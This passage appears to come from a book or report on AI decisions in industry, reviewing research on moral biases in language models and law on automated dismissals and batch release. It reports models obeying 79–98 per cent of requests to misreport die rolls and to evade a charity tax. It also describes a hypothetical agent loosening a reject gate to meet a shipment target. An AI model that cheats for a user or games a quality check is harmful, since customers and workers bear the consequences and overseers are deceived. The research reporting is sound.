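404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Language models often answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead, which is a contradiction.

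*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) measured two biases of this kind. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Yes-no bias is a tendency to favour one of those two answers whatever the question. In the first of the paper's four studies, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems. The models recommended inaction more often than the people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Unlike the people, they also answered "no" too often. On the cooperation problems, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did.

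Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found both biases again in reworded dilemmas and in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned to be a good chatbot showed both biases, but the untuned version and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maier attributes the biases to training on what a company and its users consider good behaviour. If so, high ratings and inconsistent answers may have the same cause, because developers use people's ratings to tune the models.

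Omission bias would matter at the press with the faulty guard switch. Some presses keep running until somebody agrees to stop them, and others stop unless somebody objects. A model with a strong omission bias would advise the shift leader to do nothing in either case, so the first kind would keep running and the second would stop. The outcome would depend only on the default an engineer chose, even though the worker's risk is the same at both presses.

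Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test on this principle. One of their scenarios concerns a badly injured deer. In one version a friend is waiting for your word before he kills it, and in the other he will kill it unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which counts as omission bias. Two "yes" answers count as action bias. One "yes" and one "no" are consistent, because they favour the same outcome for the deer. Eight models answered 218 such pairs:

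| Model | Omission bias (%) | Action bias (%) | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

The numbers in the first six models' names give their size in billions of parameters. In each family the larger model shows much less omission bias, so a plant that runs a small model on its own computers to save money or protect its data should test it with particular care. Gemini-2.0-Flash shows the least omission bias but the most action bias, so a low figure in one column is not enough to judge a model by. Lee and her colleagues also tried prompts that tell a model to consider moral principles before it answers.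 These made answers more consistent, but some of the reduction in omission bias came with more action bias.

The percentages overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed. The average omission bias was about 30 per cent on these scenarios and 17 per cent on a random sample of all the scenarios.

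None of those eight models was at the frontier in 2026. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on twenty dilemmas, with about 1.35 million trials. Huang examined whether a model that answers "no" to both of two opposite questions is biased towards the word "no", its position in the list of options, or rejecting a proposal. He varied the wording, order and labels separately to measure each bias on a scale where 1 is the largest possible.

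Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had a total bias of 0.91 towards "no". Of this, 0.70 came from the word itself, 0.21 from its position, and almost none from a tendency to reject what was proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, as an ordinary audit would. But when he replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model still had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Every configuration showed at least one such bias, although in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning all were small.

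Huang's other result is more favourable to the models. Their ratings of each course of action on a scale stayed fairly stable across 24 ways of asking. When they gave their decisions in free text, two other models classified the answers, and the classifications agreed in 99.3 per cent of the cases that both had scored. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from requiring a one-word answer. A firm could ask for a score or a written recommendation instead, but somebody would still have to design and test the step that turns it into a signal to run or stop the press.

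### Imitation and competence

A consistent answer can still be wrong, and it is hard to say which answer is right. Most researchers use human opinion as the standard. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 verdicts from readers. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the dilemmas to make them harder for models to recall from training data. They then asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and compared how often people and models found the behaviour acceptable.

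Where nearly all readers agreed, the models mostly agreed with them. Where readers were about evenly divided, the GPT models' split differed from theirs by 34 percentage points on average. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 kinds, and the ten most common made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions of values but 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions.

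This is awkward for firms, which need little help with cases on which everyone agrees. But the test measures how closely a model's verdicts match the split in people's verdicts, so a good judge might do badly on it. Suppose half the readers think a man should pay for his brother's studies and half do not. Someone who always gives the same verdict would be 50 points away from the readers, even though that verdict might be right.

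The older program MedEthEx shows the same difficulty on a small scale. A medical ethicist trained it by judging sample cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment, and it worked out a procedure that reproduced her judgements. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that such a program at best approximates what this one ethicist would say about a new case, and other ethicists would disagree with her. It could not even learn from two trainers who contradicted each other. In *AllotNet*, a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) says there is "no answer key" for real moral preferences, and so invented a population with known preferences and checked that the model could recover them. This test shows that the model can learn what people prefer, but their preferences could still be unjust.

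We would expect a competent model's moral answers at least to stay the same after an update, or to change for a reason that someone can state. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total benefit and less to the rights of the individual. Both outlooks have respectable defenders, but a plant that had tested its press controller with one version might get different moral advice after the update. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on whom a self-driving car should spare and found that updates do not reliably bring models' choices closer to people's. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which also studied such driving dilemmas, concludes that earlier findings about models' moral judgements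 do not hold up because their methods were unsound.

Good advice does not show fitness to decide. A reader who writes to "The Ethicist" has already picked out the facts that matter and put them in order, but at the press somebody has to notice that the worker is exhausted before anyone can weigh it. The reader can also judge the advice and reject it if it is silly, whereas a decision by a machine-centred system takes effect. And a model that recommends one thing in an essay may do another when it controls a tool. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites several studies that found such a gap between the values models state and those their actions express. A test of fitness would have to put the system in the plant, or in a good simulation of it, and record what it does.

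### Cheating through a machine

The tests described so far examined machines, but Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested the people who instruct them. They ran 13 experiments, most of them using a die-roll game that psychologists have long used to measure dishonesty. Participants see a die roll and report the number, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. They can lie, and earlier research found that people who lie in this game are also more likely to dodge fares and mislead customers. In the first experiment, every participant saw the same ten rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

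The researchers divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group of 152 reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 per cent of them were honest. The other groups had to let a program report for them, and the groups differed in how they instructed it:

- *By rules* (142 people): they stated which number the program should report for each face of the die. About 75 per cent asked for honest reports.
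- *By examples* (150 people): they chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest. About 50 per cent chose the honest set.
- *By a goal* (153 people): they set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

A second experiment with 801 people made delegation voluntary. About half of those who had the choice used the program, and their honesty followed the same pattern. It is therefore unlikely that people cheated only because the researchers had required them to use the program.

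Köbis and his colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to see herself writing a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the program. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the group that wrote rules, who had no such excuse and still cheated more than the people who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected this. They also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers.

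Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time, close to the 15 per cent figure. But they did not turn it at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated in this group chose maximum profit. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The goal dial seems to lead to more cheating than rules do, but the size of the difference depends partly on how many positions the dial has.

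The next experiments compared machines with human helpers. Köbis and his colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked the model to cheat more often than the person. The researchers then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, whom they paid extra for following them. Both almost always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 obeyed in 93 per cent of cases and the human helpers in 42 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute. Many of the human helpers gave up the extra pay to report the true numbers.

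Giving people the instructions written for the machine, and the machine those written for people, made little difference. The choice of model also made little difference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent. In a second game, participants earned money and declared it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. The model obeyed 61 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, while people obeyed 26 per cent. This time participants did ask for slightly more cheating from the machine. On average, they meant it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, compared with 85.0 per cent when a person declared it for them.

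Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness did little to stop the three newer models from cheating in the die game. The most effective warning was the sentence "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's own instruction. A firm can write such a sentence only if it has thought of that form of cheating beforehand. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the obedience rates are weak evidence about current models, which developers have trained differently. The findings about human behaviour should stay relevant for longer.

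### Targets for a sales or production agent

A production manager can instruct the reject gate at the pump-housing plant in much the same three ways. Suppose the customer accepts pores up to one millimetre wide. The manager could write a rule that passes pores up to two millimetres, but anyone could then see the fraud in the settings. He could train the gate on photographs sorted by a lenient shift. Or he could tell an AI agent to increase housing shipments by 8 per cent and let it find that loosening the gate is the quickest way to do so.

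The target resembles the profit dial because the manager names the result and leaves the means to the machine. The manager never has to state the dishonest step, and may take care not to learn of it. Köbis and colleagues mention cases outside the laboratory that seem to fit. A ride-sharing company's program urged drivers to move elsewhere to create a shortage and raise fares. A program for setting rents, whose sellers promised to pursue every chance of a higher price, led to accusations of price-fixing. The Max Planck Institute thinks that probably nobody told these systems to cheat.

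The manager's case only partly resembles the die game. In the game, the only way to earn more was to lie, so everyone who turned the dial towards profit was asking for lies. An 8 per cent increase in housings may come from shorter tool changes or a better schedule, so a manager who asks for it may be innocent. He also works among inspectors, customers and auditors who can discover a loosened gate, and the software keeps a log. But he has far more than 25 cents to gain, and somebody else suffers the consequences if a housing cracks.

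Managers also gave targets to salespeople and foremen long before AI agents existed, and some of those people cheated. The dial experiments do not show that giving a target to an agent is worse than giving the same target to a foreman, because no participant set a dial for a human helper. The obedience experiments come closer to that comparison. A foreman may refuse an instruction that plainly calls for cheating, but the models in these experiments seldom did. If the target is vague, even a foreman has less to refuse, because the manager has not explicitly asked for cheating.

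Firms can also delegate dishonesty by choosing a supplier. In a further experiment, participants could choose a helper by its past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest helpers, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A plant may be doing something similar when it buys the inspection system with the lowest advertised scrap rate without asking how many cracked parts the system lets through.

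It would be sensible, then, to write a target together with the limits the agent must not change, such as the permitted width of a pore, and to have someone other than the manager who gets the bonus check the gate. Köbis and colleagues also recommend leaving people the option not to delegate. In both the die game and the tax game, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

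### What the evidence can test

This evidence challenges the argument from rules most. Nobody wrote a moral code for the models that Russo and colleagues tested, yet they mostly gave the same answers as people in cases where people agree. If moral judgement means giving sensible answers, that counts against the claim that a machine needs such a code. But the same models did worse where people disagree, and other models changed their answers when the wording changed. Both results support the more modest worry that machines go wrong in cases unlike those they learned from. Larger and newer models may do better, so a firm would have to repeat the tests with each model.

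These results do not show whether machines understand or care. A system that felt nothing could pass every consistency test, and people who care a great deal also show omission bias. But the obedience experiments show that caring has a practical use. More than half of the human helpers in the die game refused to cheat fully, apparently because it troubled them. A firm that replaces such people with software loses a check that it may never have known it had. It can try to build refusals into the software, but it then has to foresee what the software should refuse.

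Experiments can show what people foresee, but not whom it is fair to blame. Köbis and his colleagues checked whether people understood what a program would do after learning from each of the three sets of examples. Most did, even though no one could have predicted each report. Someone who chooses the dishonest set therefore has little basis for claiming that the machine's behaviour surprised her. Matthias's premise that makers and operators cannot predict a learning machine is too broad for cases like this one.

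Opinion research cannot establish or refute a right to a human decision either. Susienka could still hold that letting software choose whom to dismiss wronged the workers in the plant even if they all accepted it, and Huq could still think a well-calibrated machine served them better even if they all objected. But the workshops suggest that people hope a human decision-maker will listen to what the form leaves out and be free to act on it.

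## Legal limits on automated decisions about workers

Many lawmakers agree that a dismissal calls for a human decision, and they use three techniques to involve a person. A *ban with exceptions* prohibits a firm from letting a machine decide alone unless certain conditions hold. A *duty that a person decide* makes the dismissal a reserved decision, which is one that a law or a firm's own rule requires a person to make. A *right to review afterwards* lets the machine decide first, but the worker can then ask a person to review the case.

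If the pump-housing plant is in Germany, several such rules restrict the dismissal, because EU data protection law applies there alongside national rules on dismissal. Suppose the man ranked last in the personnel manager's list had a low productivity score because the software did not count the three weeks he spent training a newcomer.

### Before the first score

If the employees have elected a works council, which represents them in dealings with the employer, the employer cannot decide alone to use the software. Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices for monitoring workers' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, even if the employer bought it for another purpose. The two sides must agree on how to use the software, and if they cannot, a conciliation board with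 a neutral chair decides.

The council can therefore bargain over the flaw that later leads to the man's dismissal. It could ask for software that credits training time, or for a promise that nobody will use the ranking for dismissals. Council members rarely know how a scoring model works, so since 2021 the Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever they have to assess artificial intelligence. The employer pays for the expert. The plant also needs the council's consent to any general guidelines for choosing whom to dismiss, even when an AI system drafts them. But many German plants have no works council, so their employers can skip this negotiation.

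### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A dismissal ends a contract, so its effect is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Turning down a job applicant changes no existing contract, but the preamble to the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision that people should be able to refuse. One unwelcome night shift is probably not serious enough. Scrapping the housing falls outside Article 22 because the decision is about a casting, not a person.

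A machine may still decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

None of these exceptions helps the plant much. Employers dismissed people long before scoring software existed, so it is hard to call an automatic dismissal necessary. German law contains no general permission for automatic dismissals. Europe's data protection authorities also doubt that employees can consent freely, since someone who depends on an employer for wages can seldom risk refusing.

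Article 22's ban does not apply when a firm relies on the contract or on consent, but the firm must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records or trade union membership.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle. A firm can therefore break it even if no worker objects, although the article is worded as a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions.

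Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The manager read the ranking before she signed the dismissal, so a lawyer for the plant would argue that a person took the decision and that Article 22 does not apply.

### When a score counts as the decision

The same judgment made this argument harder to make. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the results to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a rough outline of its method but kept secret how it weighted the data. In its view, it only supplied information, and the lender made the decision.

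The judges noted that, in practice, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. They held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Under SCHUFA's view, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could reply that it had made no decision.

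The ruling closely fits the manager's case if the plant buys its scores from an outside analytics firm and she dismisses whoever comes last each quarter. It is less clear whether the ruling applies if the plant calculates the scores itself. The employer then has both the data and the final say, so the gap that worried the judges does not arise. But the dismissed worker is no better off, and it would be odd if a firm could escape the ban by moving the calculation in-house.

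Until a court settles the point, a cautious employer would record how often its managers depart from the score, and why. A manager who has followed the score in each of 200 cases will struggle to show that she does not draw strongly on it. Her reasons matter as well as the count, because the score might have been right every time.

### Explaining the ranking

The man will also want to know why he came last. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit too weak.

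The judges ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, in a form that an ordinary person can follow. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be sufficient. They thought it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

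At the plant, the man might learn from a good explanation that the software counted only finished castings, and that with three more weeks at his machine he would have ranked eleventh out of forty. He could act on that. He would have learned much less from the formula for the score, even though it contains more information.

The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic only for automated decisions covered by Article 22. If a court finds that the manager really did decide for herself, the man can still ask for his personal data, but the employer may not have to explain the score as fully. A firm that gives people a larger part in its decisions may therefore have to explain less about its software.

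### The hearing and the letter

Section 102 of Germany's Works Constitution Act requires the manager to consult the works council, if there is one, before she dismisses the man. If she doesn't, the dismissal is void. She must give the council her actual reasons, and it has a week to respond to an ordinary dismissal. The council cannot veto the dismissal, but if it objects on one of the grounds in the Act and the man sues, he can usually demand to keep working until the case ends.

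This hearing can bring in facts that the ranking left out. For example, someone on the council may well know who trained the newcomer. The manager also has to explain her reasons to people who know the work, and the worker's last place in the ranking is a weak reason.

Under section 623 of the German Civil Code, notice of dismissal is valid only in writing, and the Code expressly rules out the electronic form. Someone entitled to act for the employer must sign a paper notice by hand. An email, a scanned signature or a message in the staff app does not end the employment, even if a person considered the case carefully beforehand.

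The written-form rule in section 623 is much older than AI management software, and its purpose is to provide proof and discourage haste. It requires a person to sign every dismissal, but not to consider the case first. If a manager had software print forty dismissal letters and signed them all in one morning, every letter would satisfy the rule.

The man has three weeks to challenge his dismissal in a labour court. If the firm has more than ten employees and he has worked there for more than six months, the employer must show that the dismissal was socially justified. In a 2003 case about poor performance, Germany's Federal Labour Court noted that somebody always comes last in a comparison, and it considered whether the employee was working as well as he could. A ranking cannot show this, especially one that leaves out three weeks of the man's work.

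### Dismissals that a person must decide

The EU has gone further for people who find work through apps. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies to digital labour platforms, which are firms that organise individuals' paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, using automated monitoring or decision-making systems. A courier who delivers the plant's spare parts through such an app would benefit from the directive, but the man in the foundry does not.

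Under Article 10(5) of the directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's contract or account, or any other decision of equivalent detriment, "shall be taken by a human being". The article has none of the GDPR's three exceptions, so a platform cannot automate these decisions even if the courier consents. The rule covers both employed and self-employed couriers.

The text does not define "taken", so an employee who clicks "confirm" four hundred times in a shift could claim to have taken four hundred decisions. Article 10(2) makes this arrangement harder to defend because it requires platforms to provide enough people to oversee their systems' decisions. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. However, these requirements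 apply to the people who oversee and evaluate the decisions, and the text does not specify whether the person who closes an account must also meet them.

Article 11 adds a right to have decisions reviewed. The courier can ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person who has the authority to deal with the matter. If the platform closes the account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must do the same when it refuses to pay for work, even though a person has to make that decision only if it counts as an equivalent detriment. The courier can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

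If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. This deadline can pass before the platform answers a request for review. A courier who asks for a review on the tenth day after the decision may not receive an answer until the twenty-fourth. The fines could be large enough to influence a platform, because their upper limit is the same as the GDPR's, which is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

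These limits depend on national law, because a directive obliges states to legislate and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until they have done so. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and most states missed it. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as finished, while eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania also finished in time, bringing the total to four, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report that draws on a EUobserver survey. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

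A courier in Milan should now have a national rule she can invoke when an app closes her account, while a courier in Berlin still has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and, if she is an employee, on German dismissal law. The European Commission can take states that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay 34 million euros in 2025 for its delay with a directive on whistleblowers, and suspects that some governments are delaying this one because they hope the EU will weaken it.

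Late national laws may also weaken workers' protection. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, of the European Trade Union Institute, who fears that Czechia could use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection in other sectors. Article 26 forbids states to use the directive as grounds for lowering the protection of platform workers, but it does not cover other workers, so a law meant for couriers could in principle leave a foundry worker worse off.

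### California's corroboration rule

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, will apply from 1 July 2027. It covers employees in general, so it would protect the man at the bottom of the ranking if the plant were in California.

Under the Act, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also give the worker a separate written notice explaining that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person reviewed the result, and whom to contact about it.

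In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software reads time cards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave. The employer can no longer use the software's finding to dismiss her.

The review works in this example because the reviewer opened the file. But the Act allows her to corroborate a decision either with the same data that the system used or with other information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations and interviews. At the plant, a reviewer could compare the man's score with the number of castings he made, find that the count was correct, and stop there. If she knew about the three weeks of training, she would have to call the score incomplete or misleading, but the Act does not require her to find out about it.

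Employers may also dispute that they relied "primarily" on the software. The manager could describe the ranking as one consideration among several. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the Act does not define the word "primarily" and expects lawsuits about it. The legislature partly anticipated this dispute by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

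That clause appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to the use of a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" but not for termination, which it mentions later when describing what the employer must prove. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which collects successive versions of the bill, shows that legislators removed "deactivation", the closing of a gig worker's account, from other parts of the text before they passed it. They seem to have missed this instance. A court would probably read the clause as covering dismissals, but an employer's lawyer could argue that it does not.

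The penalty is $500 per violation, which might do little to deter a large employer. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act, and prosecutors can seek further remedies in court. CalMatters reports that an earlier version of the bill let workers sue for damages, but legislators dropped that too. A collective agreement can waive the Act if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

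The Act is narrow partly because Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to the bill because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on firms that used even harmless tools. The version he signed bans decisions by software alone and requires human review in California, but only for discipline and dismissal, not for hiring, promotion or pay.

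### Letting the machine decide first

The United Kingdom has moved towards reviewing automated decisions after they are made. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A British firm may now let software make most significant decisions alone, but it must tell people about these decisions and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law still bans software from making significant decisions alone using sensitive data, with some exceptions.

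UK data protection law no longer stops an employer from letting software dismiss a worker, as long as a person is available afterwards to review the decision and the software used no sensitive data. Employment law may still prevent it, because an employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal, and a tribunal will ask whether the employer acted reasonably. That would be hard to show if the employer never investigated the employee's output or met with them before sending the dismissal letter. Many workers with too little service to bring a claim are protected only by the relaxed data protection rules.

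The choice of legal technique matters most when the worker does nothing. Under a ban on automated decisions or a duty to have a person decide, the firm must act lawfully whether or not the worker complains. A right to review afterwards helps only if the worker knows about it and uses it, and by then he may already have lost wages. Such a right could be adequate for a roster. A worker whom the planning program has put on the wrong night shift can ask the shift leader to change it by Thursday, and having someone consider every shift beforehand would take a lot of work for little benefit. A dismissal is harder to reverse, which is a reason to involve a human decision-maker earlier.

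In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change to the EU's own Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would have listed the conditions under which firms may make automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also have made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would have removed the easiest objection to an employer's claim that it needs automatic dismissals, which is that a manager could have made the decision.

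The member states do not appear to have accepted this. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, seemed to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes GDPR amendments in that position on matters such as pseudonymised data, excessive requests and research, but none on automated decisions. This fits EDRi's account, although the law firm's summary could have left out a small amendment.

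The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position when the Council agreed, and negotiations can begin only once it has, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The rewording could still return in those talks. The existing Article 22 still applies, and a firm that plans its dismissals around the Commission's proposal would take a considerable risk.

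### More than a signature

Critics object that these rules require only a signature. The software picks the worker, the manager signs, and the firm has a human decision on file. The objection is correct for the German written-form rule. Experiments and field studies can measure how often reviewers change a machine's decision, but judges have already had to decide how little a person can do before the law treats the decision as the machine's.

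The best-known ruling came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. It argued that employees on a specialist team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that Uber had not adequately shown how qualified the employees were or what they had assessed, and that nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. They concluded that the employees' involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

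In the Ola case, Ola's software assigned drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile before any dismissal, and the judges also treated both as automated decisions that Ola had to explain. A firm may therefore be making automated decisions earlier in the process even if a person carefully makes the final one.

Regulators apply a similar test. The EU's data protection authorities say in their Article 22 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. California's privacy agency has adopted rules that require a reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently.

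The personnel manager has the authority to decide, since nobody forced her to follow the ranking. But she would probably fail the rest of the test, because she looked at one page, did not ask what the software left out, and never spoke to the man. To do better, she would have to check his records, ask his shift leader about the low figures, let him respond, and write down the reasons for her decision. That might take an afternoon, which is not long for a decision about someone's job, though a platform that closes thousands of accounts a month will find it harder to spend that long on each one.

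After that afternoon she could still dismiss him. Article 22 governs who makes the decision but does not guarantee that it will be fair, so he would have to argue about fairness in the labour court. The critics' objection also still partly holds, because a firm can teach its managers to write a convincing paragraph about every name on the list. In the Amsterdam case, Uber's failure to supply convincing evidence counted against it. Better-prepared employers will have the paperwork ready, and judges will see it only if workers bring a case.

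## Laws on decisions about products, plants and companies

The laws on dismissal protect the person the decision is about. Industrial law also reserves for people some decisions about things, such as a batch of tablets or the control rods of a reactor, where nobody's dignity is at stake. Lawmakers mostly want a competent person to have checked, and they want to be able to identify that person afterwards. For some other decisions, they expect a machine to act without waiting for anyone.

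### Releasing a batch of medicine

If a factory in Ireland presses two million blood-pressure tablets in one batch, they cannot go on sale until a Qualified Person certifies the batch. This applies even when instruments have weighed the tablets and measured the active substance, and software has found every result within its limit.

The EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every medicine manufacturer to have at least one such person permanently available. This person normally needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related science, and two years' practical experience of testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer. The directive does not mention AI, but software cannot qualify because it cannot hold a degree, and the directive makes no exception for software that judges batches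 more accurately than a pharmacist.

Under Article 51 of the same EU directive, she is responsible for ensuring that each batch complies with national law and with the marketing authorisation, the licence to sell that medicine. She must certify this in a register that inspectors can consult for at least five years. The regulator decided whether the tablets were worth taking when it authorised the medicine, so she does not certify that.

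The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), requires her to personally ensure that the manufacturer's authorisation permits the certification, that the firm has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. She is also responsible for another 21 points, including the test results, the training of staff and the origin of the ingredients, but she may delegate this work to trained staff or outside firms. She will have to rely on the factory's quality system, and the guidelines require her to have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

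Software can therefore do most of the checking, but a Qualified Person must certify the batch. Until she does, the batch has to stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site, even if the only Qualified Person is ill. This is level 5 on the National Research Council's scale of automation, where nothing happens until a person approves.

Her decision is usually routine, but it can require judgement when something unexpected happens. Suppose a dryer ran two degrees too hot for twenty minutes. If the tablets failed a registered specification as a result, she cannot certify them under the procedure for unexpected deviations. If they met all their specifications, she may consider certifying the batch, provided that the factory investigates the fault and a risk assessment concludes that the fault's effect on quality, safety and effectiveness is negligible. A program could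 estimate the effect of the extra heat, but somebody has to decide whether the investigation was thorough enough to support that conclusion.

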